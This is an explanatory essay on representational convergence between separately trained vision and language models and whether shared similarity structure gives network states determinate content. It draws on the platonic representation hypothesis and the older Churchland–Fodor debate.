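# Representational convergence across AI models as evidence for determinate content in neural networks

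## What convergence is and what it would have to show about content

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks, as they grow larger or more capable, to become more alike in which items they represent as similar and which as different. Researchers have reported it among vision models, and also between vision models trained on images and language models trained on text. In 2024, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the platonic representation hypothesis to explain it. They suggested that all these networks are approaching the same statistical model of the world that produced their data. If they are right, convergence may bear on the old philosophical problem of what makes an internal state of a brain or machine stand for one thing rather than another. But it may show only that the networks absorbed the same regularities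 from similar data.

### Vectors, distances and alignment

A neural network converts each input into lists of numbers. When a vision model processes a photograph of a dog, each artificial neuron in a given layer takes on some level of activation, and those activations, listed in order, form a vector. Machine learning researchers call this vector the network's *representation* of the photograph. An observer can learn very little from the individual numbers. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that two runs of the same training algorithm on the same dataset will produce vectors for the word "cat" that point in different directions, because each run starts from random values. The relations between "cat" and all the other words are preserved across runs. This pattern of relations, with some items near one another and others far apart, is the network's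 similarity structure.

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA), a standard way to compare two similarity structures. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes how it works. The researcher records each system's activity pattern for every item, computes the distance between every pair of patterns within each system, and then correlates the two sets of distances. The method doesn't require knowing which neuron in one system corresponds to which unit in the other.

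Suppose network A has two units in the layer under study and network B has three. For a dog, a wolf and a car, A produces the vectors (1, 4), (1, 5) and (5, 1), while B produces (1, 3, 4), (2, 5, 6) and (7, 1, 1). The two networks' vectors have different numbers of entries, but the straight-line distances within each network can still be compared. A third network, C, groups things by where they are found, so it puts dogs near cars because both are common in streets.

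| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and wolf | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| dog and car | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| wolf and car | 5.7 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

The distances in A and B correlate at 0.997, and those in A and C correlate at −0.59. Three items make a poor test, because two unrelated networks would rank three distances identically one time in six. But *n* items give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances, so a hundred items give 4,950.

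Other scores use the same data. The mutual nearest-neighbour score finds each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both systems, then averages the fraction of neighbours that the two systems share. With *k* = 1, networks A and B score 1, while A and C score one third, because only the car has the same nearest neighbour (the dog) in both. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also runs from 0 to 1, but it measures overall agreement, and the largest directions of variation dominate it. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model a picture and the language model the picture's caption, and treat the pair as a single item.

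Representational alignment is the degree of agreement on some such score. Convergence is alignment that rises with size or capability. Both depend on what counts as the same. RSA on straight-line distances, for example, ignores rotations, because rotating all of a network's vectors together doesn't change the distances between them. A measure can also ignore too many differences. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cites a result by Kornblith and colleagues about measures that ignore every invertible linear transformation. If the layers have at least as many units as there are test items, and the activation matrices have full row rank, such a measure gives every pair of networks the same score. The paper adds that two networks may agree on one collection of inputs and differ on another, so a claim of convergence is always about a particular collection.

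### States with content

Every network has representations in the sense used so far, since any layer's response to an input counts as one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, treats this as the most permissive of three notions of representation. Under this notion, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A state therefore cannot misrepresent anything. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image will reach left for an object on the right, yet their visual states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's. The notion also doesn't settle what a state is about. A simple cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two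 objects and an element of texture, all at once. Of the two stricter notions, one requires that the system could use the information for its goals, and the other requires that it actually does.

Philosophers usually reserve the word "representation" for states with content, that is, states that stand for something and can get it wrong. It is difficult to say what fixes that content. Suppose a network trained on captioned photographs has a state that becomes active for nearly every picture of a dog and for the word "dog". The state may stand for dogs themselves, for dog-like images (certain arrangements of fur, ears and muzzle on a flat surface), or for the pattern of the word "dog" appearing near words like "leash", "bark" and "vet". These nearly always occur together in the training data, so the state correlates with all of them. Suppose a photograph of a plush toy dog also activates the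 state. The network has misrepresented the toy if the state's content is *dog*, but not if it is *dog-like image*.

The state has determinate content if some fact about the network rules out all the candidates but one. That fact might lie in the training history, in what later layers do with the state, or in the structure the state belongs to. The content is indeterminate if no such fact exists, but not if the fact exists and nobody has found it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a well-known version of this difficulty, Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, to argue that alignment alone cannot show what networks represent.

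A dog resembles a wolf more than it resembles a car. A picture of a dog likewise resembles a picture of a wolf more than a picture of a car, and the word "dog" probably shares more of its usual neighbouring words with "wolf" than with "car". Networks A and B could therefore produce their distances whether their states stood for the things themselves, pictures of them, or words for them. A larger set of items might distinguish these candidates, as network C suggests. Streets contain dogs and cars together, so a structure based on where things are found differs from one based on anatomy.

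Whether neural networks have determinate content matters for representationalist theories of consciousness, which hold that phenomenal character, what an experience is like for whoever has it, depends on what the experience represents. When someone sees a ripe tomato, on the account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), the redness in their visual field is the redness that their experience attributes to the tomato. Representing red is not enough, since the written word "red" does that too, so strong representationalists add that the representation must be of the right kind, for instance one that a visual system produces. If the content of such a state were indeterminate between red and some other property, then either there would be no fact about what the experience is like, or something other than content would have to settle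 it, which gives up part of the theory. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, states a conditional requirement: if internal states alone determine experience, then the state of perceiving a red square cannot equally encode a green triangle. Lässig measures ambiguity as the conditional entropy *H*(*I*|*R*), the uncertainty about the interpretation *I* once the representation *R* is given. The requirement concerns what a state is about, so a blurred patch at the edge of vision can still meet it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates the worry about indeterminacy with a digital circuit that computes AND if five volts stands for 1, and OR if five volts stands for 0. Evidence that shared structure makes content determinate would remove one obstacle to applying representationalism to networks, though determinate content would not be sufficient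 for experience.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim that networks which differ in objective, data and modality are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". By such a model they mean a representation of the joint probability distribution over the events that generate the data. A photograph and a written description can record the same event, and a network that models either record well enough gets closer to modelling the event itself. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world outside only from shadows on a wall. Training data are the shadows, and Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks recover ever better representations of what casts them. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They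 Encode Reality*, the senior author, Phillip Isola, explained the alignment of vision and language models by calling them "shadows of the same world".

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues called the possibility that good networks are alike the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis adds that the representation these networks share reflects the statistics of an underlying reality. They expect convergence for three reasons: fewer representations can serve many tasks than a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best available solution, and deep networks favour simple fits to their data. Ramidi and Scharp object that this would explain why shared structure grows, but not why it exists at all. The objection seems only partly fair, since networks would have to share some structure if the range of workable solutions were narrow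 enough.

"Reality" means something more modest here than the reference to Plato suggests. In the formal version of the hypothesis, the world is a sequence of discrete events, and the shared structure records how often pairs of events occur close together relative to chance. Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. They offer this formal version as one candidate among others, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on what networks converge to.

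Huh and colleagues also relate their idea to convergent realism in the philosophy of science, the view that science is converging on the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* lists this among the commitments of the strong realism that Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd advocated in the 1970s. Landau and Keren think the comparison pushes the hypothesis from a modest reading, on which networks come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, to a strong one, on which they recover the structure of reality itself. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan, the best-known critic of the view, lists the claim that later theories are closer to the truth separately from the claim that the terms of mature theories genuinely refer. The analogy has a further gap here, because physicists already mean something by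 the word "electron", while it is disputed whether a vector refers to anything.

Ramidi and Scharp separate five theses that run together in the original paper:

- *Alignment*: vectors from different languages and modalities have a common structure.
- *Convergence*: the common structure is growing.
- *Accuracy*: the common structure accurately represents the world.
- *Increasing accuracy*: it does so more and more accurately.
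- *Fundamental reality*: it represents the fundamental structure of reality.

Alignment is the weakest thesis, since each of the others entails it but not vice versa. Convergence entails only alignment. Increasing accuracy and fundamental reality each entail accuracy, but neither entails convergence, since networks' representations could become more accurate while their degree of agreement stayed the same. Ramidi and Scharp accept alignment, reject fundamental reality and take no position on the others. They use the name "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" for the thesis about fundamental reality, which is stronger than the claim Huh and colleagues define.

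One of their examples shows that representations can align without being accurate. The vector for the English word "dragon" is close to those for "serpent" and "monster", and the vector for its Portuguese counterpart is close to those for "serpente" and "monstro". The two languages share this structure even though dragons don't exist. Accuracy also requires content of some kind, just as a street plan can be accurate or inaccurate only if something settles which town it represents. An argument from alignment to accuracy therefore needs a reason to think that the shared structure is about the world at all.

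### Four explanations of agreement

Two networks may score highly on a measure of alignment because both have captured the structure of the things their data came from. The cause may also be the data itself, whose statistics partly reflect people's choices about what to photograph and write down. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary photographs record only wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres, usually from human eye height, and that image compression discards detail people tend not to notice. A third possible cause is common design. Many networks share training objectives that impose a similar geometry on whatever they learn, and Huh and colleagues concede that researchers' preference for human-like systems and the hardware available to them may make models more alike. Finally, the cause may be the measuring method. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation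 Hypothesis* (2026), found that model size and the way researchers combine scores across layers can inflate the result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) starts from this finding.

A finding favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Suppose that several vision models learn from the same photographs and the stronger ones agree more. This is equally likely whether they are getting better at capturing the world (the "world" explanation) or the quirks of that dataset (the "data" explanation). A finding *E* multiplies the odds of "world" against "data" by the ratio *P*(*E*|world)/*P*(*E*|data), so if both probabilities are, say, 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence, and agreement between a vision model and a language model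 is better still, as Quanta Magazine notes. But Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, objects there that the Wikipedia pictures and captions in the original experiment contained very similar information by design. To the extent that they did, the data explanation also predicts the agreement.

The world and the training data may both explain convergence. People who go hiking come across mountains, trails and tents together, and they use the words together when they write about it. Ramidi and Scharp base their explanation of alignment on cases like this. They argue that patterns in the world as people experience it cause patterns in text and images, which networks then encode. A language model's structure could then come entirely from the statistics of text and still depend indirectly on mountains. This would explain why models agree, but it would not determine what their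 representations are about. Mountains shape people's experience, which shapes what they write, which shapes the model's vector, and the vector correlates with all of these.

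## The earlier debate over similarity as a theory of content

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, philosophers argued over whether similarity relations among a network's states could determine what each state is about. The networks were tiny by present standards, and the philosophers cared about them mainly as models of human minds. Paul Churchland's work started the argument. *Churchland on Connectionism* (2012) credits a 1986 paper with making him connectionism's ambassador to philosophy. Connectionism is the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked his view, under the name *state-space semantics*, in a 1992 book.

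### Content as position

The state space of a layer with *n* units has *n* dimensions, one for each unit's activation, so every activation pattern is a point in it. Churchland proposed that a state's content depends on where its point lies. One of his illustrations was a simplified space for faces, with dimensions for features such as nose width. Each face has its own region, and faces that people find alike lie close together. According to *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), Churchland held in his later book *Plato's Camera* that a network learns a many-dimensional map of the similarities and differences among the things it is sensitive to, and that a concept is a dense region of that map.

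Treating concepts as places that can be nearer or further apart fits two psychological findings that Laakso and Cottrell (1998) mention in *How Can I Know What You Think?* People largely agree about which things are similar, and they identify a word faster if a related word comes just before it.

A point's "position" can mean its coordinates on the axes or its distances to the other points. Churchland began with the coordinates. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea 2003) recounts that by 1998 Churchland had switched to the relations among points and added a second factor, the points' causal relations to stable features of the environment.

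### Shared dimensions and shared meanings

Fodor and Lepore originally objected that two people's concepts have comparable coordinates only if their spaces have the same dimensions, so something must make a dimension of one space the same as a dimension of the other. Churchland could not answer that the two dimensions mean the same thing, because sameness of meaning was what he had to explain. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) return to the space for faces, where replacing the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner as a dimension changes which faces are neighbours. Distances therefore track similarity of content only if the dimensions are the right ones, and Churchland had not said what makes them right.

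The dimensions also need content. If a dimension gets its content from its position in some further space, a regress begins. Churchland might say instead that a dimension means *red* because red things cause activity along it. But then the concept DOG could mean *dog* simply because dogs cause it, and its position in the space would not be needed to explain its content. This is a serious difficulty for any theory on which structure determines content, because something has to connect the structure to the world, and that connection may be enough to determine content without the structure.

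They also argue that even if Churchland had a measure of similar meaning, it could not replace sameness of meaning. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead. If "dead" applied to any condition similar enough to death, "Nixon is dead" could be true while Nixon was still alive. This counts against the idea that two minds need only roughly similar contents, but not against the idea that similarities among one system's states give each state a single exact content. Shea also points out that a defender of rough similarity can treat identical content as the limiting case of a perfect match, even if no two systems ever reach it.

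### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Aarre Laakso, a philosopher, and Garrison Cottrell, a computer scientist, answered the objection about dimensions by comparing only the distances between points within each space, as neuroscientists later did with RSA. On their account, points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces.

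Laakso and Cottrell then trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They compared the networks at the hidden layer, which lies between input and output. Networks with different input codes stood in for species with different sense organs. Three of the four codes used readings of the light from each sample at 12 wavelengths. One gave the network 12 decimal values, another wrote each value as eight binary digits, and a third spread each value over five units. The fourth code gave the network only the sample's number, from 001 to 627, as three digits. The numbers still carried information about colour because the samples were in colour order, with the first 115 red and the next 120 yellow.

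In the first experiment, five networks with three hidden units each learned from each code, starting from different random weights. The second experiment used a fuller light code, with 61 readings per sample, and a variant of the list-number code. Its networks had from one to ten hidden units, but those with one or two failed to learn the task.

| Networks compared | Experiment | Correlation between distances |
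|---|---|---|
| Same code, different starting weights | 1 | above 0.87 |
| Different light codes | 1 | above 0.8 |
| Light code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 2 | 0.934 on average |
| List-number code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 2 | 0.934 on average |
| Light code against list-number code | 2 | about 0.3 |

The number of hidden units made almost no difference, so two spaces can have nearly the same similarity structure without having the same number of dimensions. The hidden layers did not just copy their inputs. In the second experiment, distances among hidden activations correlated with distances among inputs at only 0.23 for the light code and 0.33 for the list numbers.

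The evidence for agreement between "species" is weaker, because the input codes were more alike than Laakso and Cottrell had expected. The decimal code and the spread-out code correlated at nearly 1 before any training, and the binary code correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the list-number code was almost unrelated to the others, and the networks that used it agreed less with the rest. In the second experiment the correlation was about 0.3, so one network's distances account for roughly 9 per cent of the variance in the other's. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason for the low correlation.

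All the networks also learned the same five labels, which produces some agreement by itself. Suppose two networks each gather the samples into five tight clusters of equal size, one for each label, and place the clusters at random. In both networks, samples with the same label are then closer together than samples with different labels. If the distances between clusters have a standard deviation of 30 per cent of their average, the distances between samples in one network correlate with those in the other at about 0.7, although the networks have only the labels in common. For the labels alone to produce a correlation of 0.93, the clusters would have to be almost equally far apart, so networks with the same input code probably also shared some of the arrangement of the clusters.

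Laakso and Cottrell's fuller study, *Content and cluster analysis* (2000), compared the rank order of the distances. Shea reports that the networks again arranged the samples similarly, as long as they had at least three hidden units. Townsend (2023) extended the method to simple face-recognition networks and found that the relations among categories of faces can vary between networks. The agreement over colours therefore doesn't necessarily extend to other tasks.

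### From similar brain states to similar contents

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work "a decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused neural spaces with semantic spaces. The dimensions of a neural space are the activities of individual neurons or units, while those of a semantic space are properties that the thinker takes things to have, such as being heavy. Laakso and Cottrell had compared neural spaces. Showing that states in corresponding neural positions have similar contents takes a further argument, which Fodor and Lepore could not find in Churchland's work. They compare the question of how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states to the question of how tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, and say it has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

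They also gave a counterexample in which one person thinks of rocks only in terms of hardness, colour and weight. Another person places rocks at the same position on those dimensions but also believes that they are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet the two people don't seem to share a concept of rocks. Shea answers that the objection wrongly treats each hidden unit as a dimension of meaning. The colour networks support him, since adding units barely changed how the networks arranged the samples. This removes a reason for thinking that the contents must differ, but it doesn't show that they are the same.

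Laakso and Cottrell's method depends on more than structure. To correlate two sets of distances, a researcher has to know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other, and Laakso and Cottrell paired points by the colour sample that produced them. Suppose one network has learned five musical tones, another has learned five shades of grey, and the internal states have the same spacing in both. If matching distances were sufficient for sameness of content, the states for the middle tone and the middle grey would represent the same thing. Churchland could avoid this result by appealing to his second factor, since tones cause the states in one network and greys cause them in the other, but he would then be using causes rather than distances to distinguish the contents.

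### Similarity in the world

Laakso and Cottrell compared one network with another, while the vision scientist Shimon Edelman was more interested in how an internal state could match the world. In 1998 he proposed that the visual system represents similarities between shapes instead of reconstructing each shape. He borrowed the idea of a "second-order isomorphism" from the psychologist Roger Shepard. This is a structural correspondence in which relations among internal states match relations among the things they stand for. The state for a square doesn't have to be square, but it should be more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a flash of green light.

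Edelman described a mechanism that could produce the match. A visual system contains a set of classifiers, each trained on many views of one reference object. A classifier responds less strongly the more a new shape differs from its reference object, but its response changes little with the angle of view. Together, the responses locate the new shape relative to the reference objects. If the classifiers for cats, sheep and cows respond strongly and the others respond weakly, the new shape is probably a four-legged animal. If the internal states preserve the ranking of distances between all pairs of shapes, that ranking is enough to recover the original arrangement, apart from its orientation and scale.

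*The notion of distal similarity is ill defined* (1998), a commentary on Edelman's proposal, objects that he has no clear notion of similarity among the shapes themselves, so his mapping connects two descriptions rather than a description and the world. Edelman did need a set of parameters to measure how far apart two shapes are, but he argued that the exact choice was not critical. That is plausible for choices that rank the shapes in roughly the same way. Measurements of legs and muzzles will put a dog nearer to a wolf than to a cow, but coat colours may not. The problem of choosing dimensions that Fodor and Lepore raised for minds therefore also arises for the things that minds represent.

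Training also gave Edelman's classifiers a connection to the world that did not come from structure. Each had learned from views of a particular object, which tied the whole arrangement to those objects.

### Clusters as bearers of content

In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) calls for researchers to be explicit about which things in a network bear content. His earlier thesis identifies them as clusters of points in the hidden layer's state space. Trained networks often classify new inputs correctly, and these inputs often fall into clusters that formed during training. Shea infers that a new input falls into a cluster because it shares a property with the training samples there. On his account, a cluster represents the property that its samples share, that distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters, and that is causally or constitutively relevant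 to what the network's outputs represent. The hidden layer of NETtalk, a 1987 network that converted written text into phonemes, separated vowels from consonants as a step towards identifying individual sounds.

On this account, the network misrepresents a new sample if the sample falls into a cluster but lacks the corresponding property. New samples can also expose a mistaken interpretation of the network. Shea retells an unpublished case in which researchers trained a network to recognise photographs containing tanks. The tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so *tank* and *morning light* fitted the network's responses equally well. The network had learned to distinguish morning from afternoon light, and therefore failed badly on a new batch.

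In Shea's account, similarity structure only determines which activation patterns count as the same state; the distances between clusters are not part of what the clusters mean. A cluster's content depends on the samples that fall into it and on the content of the outputs, which in these networks comes from the intentions of the people who built them. Shea also has to exclude artificial candidates such as *red or blue or green or yellow*, so he allows only properties that can figure in natural laws. Some such restriction is hard to avoid because, as the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell in 1928, almost any large enough collection of things can be arranged to fit a given structure.

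Shea therefore accepts a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as evidence of shared content only when the networks have learned to give the same outputs for the same samples. Even then, he considers the test too strict, because two networks' clusters could have the same contents but be arranged differently.

Researchers no longer doubt that they can compare networks without matching individual units. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* reports that there are too many competing ways to do it, and that it is still unclear what it means for two systems to be alike. What the compared structures are about is a separate problem, which Laakso and Cottrell's networks illustrate. Suppose that longer training had raised the correlation between a light-code network and a list-number network from 0.3 to 1, and that both had formed a cluster for the red samples. The list-number network received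 no readings of light. Its cluster would correlate equally well with being red and with being among the first 115 items on a list, and the distances would be compatible with either content. On Shea's account the cluster might still mean *red*, but that would depend on the researchers having labelled the output "red" and sorted the list by colour.

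## Similarity measured between vision models and language models

Unlike Laakso and Cottrell, who built their colour networks in order to compare them, Huh and colleagues used networks that other groups had already trained on large collections of photographs or text. They measured how far the networks' similarity structures agreed. According to Quanta Magazine, the project began in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers could see that larger networks trained on more data got better at many tasks, but they couldn't say why, and the four at MIT started meeting to discuss how scaling affects internal representations. They argued their view in a position paper, supporting it with a survey of earlier findings and new measurements.

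### Counting shared neighbours

Their main measure was the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is an average over items. If *A*(*i*) and *B*(*i*) are the sets of the *k* items nearest to item *i* in the two networks, leaving out *i* itself, that item's score is:

*s*(*i*) = |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*

With *k* = 3, a vision model might place a picture of a lighthouse nearest to pictures of a church tower, a windmill and a cliff, while a language model places its caption nearest to captions describing a cliff, a harbour and a shipwreck. Only the cliff is in both sets, so the lighthouse scores one third. The measure ignores order and distance within each set, so the score would be the same if the cliff were the vision model's first neighbour rather than its third. It also ignores everything outside the sets. Neither model has made a mistake, because a lighthouse looks like a windmill and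 people who write about lighthouses tend to mention shipwrecks.

Unrelated networks would still share a few neighbours by chance. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) puts the expected score at about 0.0098 for ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the sizes used in the main experiment. That is roughly one shared neighbour for every ten items.

### Seventy-eight vision models

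The first experiment compared 78 vision models with one another. Huh and colleagues ran them on 1,000 photographs of scenes from Places-365 and scored the alignment of each pair with *k* = 10. They also tested how well each model's representations transferred to the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark by fitting a linear classifier to the model's vectors for each task. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they had solved and averaged the alignment within each group. The models that solved the most tasks were the most closely aligned with one another, while the weak models differed from one another in many ways.

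This result cannot separate the effect of competence from the effect of similar training data. Seventeen of the models were vision transformers, a type of network behind many current image systems, and one was an untrained network with random weights. The other 60 were smaller networks of an older design, and 56 of those had each learned from one of a series of image collections, many of them synthetic. The models that transferred badly had therefore probably seen few real photographs, and any two of them had usually seen different substitutes. The strong models had mostly learned from large sets of photographs, so their training data was more alike.

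### Pictures against captions

In the second experiment, Huh and colleagues compared vision transformers with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, so the two networks in each pair had learned from different kinds of data. They compared each pair on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Since nobody knew which layers would agree, they scored every layer of one model against every layer of the other and kept the highest score. For the language models, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a caption. Using only the last token's vector showed no strong alignment.

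The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Prediction skill was measured as 1 minus the number of bits per byte over four million tokens of web text, since a model that predicts well can be used to compress text into fewer bits. Alignment also rose with the quality of the vision model. CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures to captions, had the highest alignment scores, which fell after further training on image classification alone. CLIP's high scores are what one would expect if the alignment score detects something that pictures and captions share, but because CLIP learned from both, it is weak evidence for convergence between separately trained systems.

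Alignment reached about 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, about sixteen times as many as chance would give. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences. For comparison, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) scored newer models on the same Wikipedia pairs. Three of the models, SigLIP 2, CLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, had learned from pictures and text together.

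| Comparison on the Wikipedia pairs | Score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated networks (expected) | 0.01 |
| SigLIP 2, pictures against captions | 0.08 |
| DINOv3 (vision only) against Qwen3-8B (language) | 0.14 |
| CLIP, pictures against captions | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, pictures against captions | 0.22 |
| Two language models | about 0.5 |
| Two vision models | 0.54 |

Even models trained jointly on pictures and text score at most 0.22 with these short, noisy captions, so 0.16 is a respectable result for models trained separately. But in the last two rows, models that receive the same kind of input share about half their neighbours, so random variation between trained networks can't explain most of the disagreement between a vision model and a language model.

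### Benchmarks, captions and the choice of score

If networks converge on an accurate model of the world, the better-aligned ones should also be more useful. Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing each language model's alignment with the vision model DINOv2 to its scores on two benchmarks. Scores on Hellaswag, a test of common sense, rose linearly with alignment. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, stayed low until alignment was fairly high and then climbed steeply. But larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the correlation could arise even if alignment doesn't contribute to performance.

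Later results suggest that alignment with vision models is linked more closely to a language model's general knowledge than to its arithmetic. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models, many of them newer, on photographs with long captions written by people. Alignment correlated at 0.66 with scores on MMLU, an exam in many school and university subjects, and at 0.73 with scores on the science questions of the ARC Challenge, but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Photographs show much of the general knowledge that MMLU and ARC test, and very little arithmetic. On the original Wikipedia captions, the correlation with MMLU was weaker, at 0.46. Koepke and colleagues found that alignment on those captions levels off among recent models.

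Language models align better with vision models when the captions are more detailed. Huh and colleagues found this by having a language model shorten very full descriptions of pictures to various lengths, and Herbst and colleagues found the same with other photographs. One of the full captions in the Herbst study describes a stuffed bear down to its tan paws, the drawers behind it and the shadows on the wall, while the shortest version keeps the bear, the floor, the dresser, a hat, a bow, a paddle, a toy cube and the light. Huh and colleagues had expected the result, because two representations can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. But someone who thought the models had merely absorbed overlapping data would also predict it, since a text that repeats more of a picture's contents should align better with the picture.

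Huh and colleagues first measured similarity with CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They switched to comparing nearest neighbours because they considered CKA too strict. CKA takes account of exactly how dissimilar a network makes an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. Changing measures after a weak result makes it more likely that a strong one will appear by chance. There is some protection against that here, because they also tried a version of CKA restricted to items that are near neighbours in both networks. This version is the same as ordinary CKA when the neighbourhood includes all the items, and the trend became clearer as they made the neighbourhood smaller. The weak trend under ordinary CKA also depended on the details of the analysis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of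 models and found that uncorrected CKA rose strongly with language skill, although most of that rise disappeared after a correction for model size.

Matching close neighbours is also a weaker standard than Laakso and Cottrell's, which required all the distances to match. Two networks could share every set of ten nearest neighbours and still place more distant items quite differently.

### Why networks might converge

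Training searches for a function that the network can compute and that has a low average error on the data, usually with some preference for simple functions. Huh and colleagues propose a way that each part of this process could cause representations to converge.

Every task rules out the representations that cannot support it. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness. If it must also name animals and judge which object is nearer, brightness is not enough. Fewer representations work for all three tasks, and those that do are presumably more alike. On this view, predicting text counts as many tasks at once, since the next word may depend on grammar in one sentence and on geography in another.

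The second cause is size. If some representation is the best possible one for a given training objective, two small networks may be unable to compute it and learn different approximations, whereas two large networks can both get close to it. This applies to networks with different objectives only if those objectives have similar best representations, which Huh and colleagues assume but don't demonstrate for the models they compared.

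According to Huh and colleagues, deep networks favour simple fits, which is why even a network with a billion parameters doesn't fit the data in some needlessly complicated way of its own. Engineers often add penalties that encourage simplicity, but the tendency exists without them. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that it grows stronger as networks get larger.

In their argument about tasks, Huh and colleagues reason that a network trained on more data will do better on the whole distribution from which the data came, which they call "reality". For the models in their experiments, that distribution is more accurately the pictures and sentences that people put on the internet. More data of this kind, larger networks and a bias toward simplicity would make models converge just as well if they were all approaching a good model of the internet rather than of the world. The experiments also don't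 separate these three causes, because off-the-shelf models differ in size, data and training method all at once.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Some information is specific to one modality. A description cannot fully convey a total solar eclipse, and it is unclear what photograph would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their mathematical argument for convergence strictly holds only if each kind of observation preserves all the information in the underlying event. Otherwise, they expect alignment to rise only to a ceiling set by the information the inputs share and the capacity of the models. They had not seen the same convergence in robotics, where slow and expensive hardware limits the supply of data. They also don't expect it of specialised systems, since a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little use for a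 common representation. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago pointed out another limit to Quanta Magazine, the reliance on a single dataset. Isola replied that he finds cases where models do converge more compelling than those where they may not, because the aim of science is to find what is universal. That is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but it can't establish how widespread convergence is.

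### Where alignment arises and what it follows

A nearest-neighbour score does not show what two models have in common. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, tried to find out by changing the pictures and captions, using a different measure. They fitted a linear map on most of their 1,000 picture-caption pairs to predict one model's vectors from the other's, then checked how well the predictions correlated with the actual vectors for the remaining pairs. A linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so two models may do well on this test without having the same neighbours. The main results held, though somewhat more weakly, when they used CKA.

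Alignment was low in the early layers of both kinds of model and highest in the middle to late layers. Even early layers of a language model could predict the late layers of a vision model, but early vision layers predicted no layer of a language model well. A plausible reason is that a caption containing the word "dog" already identifies the dog, while a vision model has to identify it from pixels. Herbst and colleagues found a similar pattern with nearest neighbours, and the final layers were never the best aligned.

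Turning a photograph grey or rotating it by 15 degrees had little effect on alignment in the main set of models. In three other families of language models, grey pictures reduced alignment slightly, perhaps because captions often mention colours. Removing the background around the objects lowered alignment, and removing the objects while keeping the background lowered it further. Alignment was also lower when captions were cut down to their nouns, or to nouns and verbs, and lowest when the words were put in random order. So alignment depends mostly on which things are in the scene and how they go together, and much less on how the image looks. This is evidence against the idea that alignment comes from some superficial property of the files. It doesn't settle whether the models' states are about dogs or about the word "dog", because deleting the dog from a photograph also deletes the part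 of the picture that the caption's words match.

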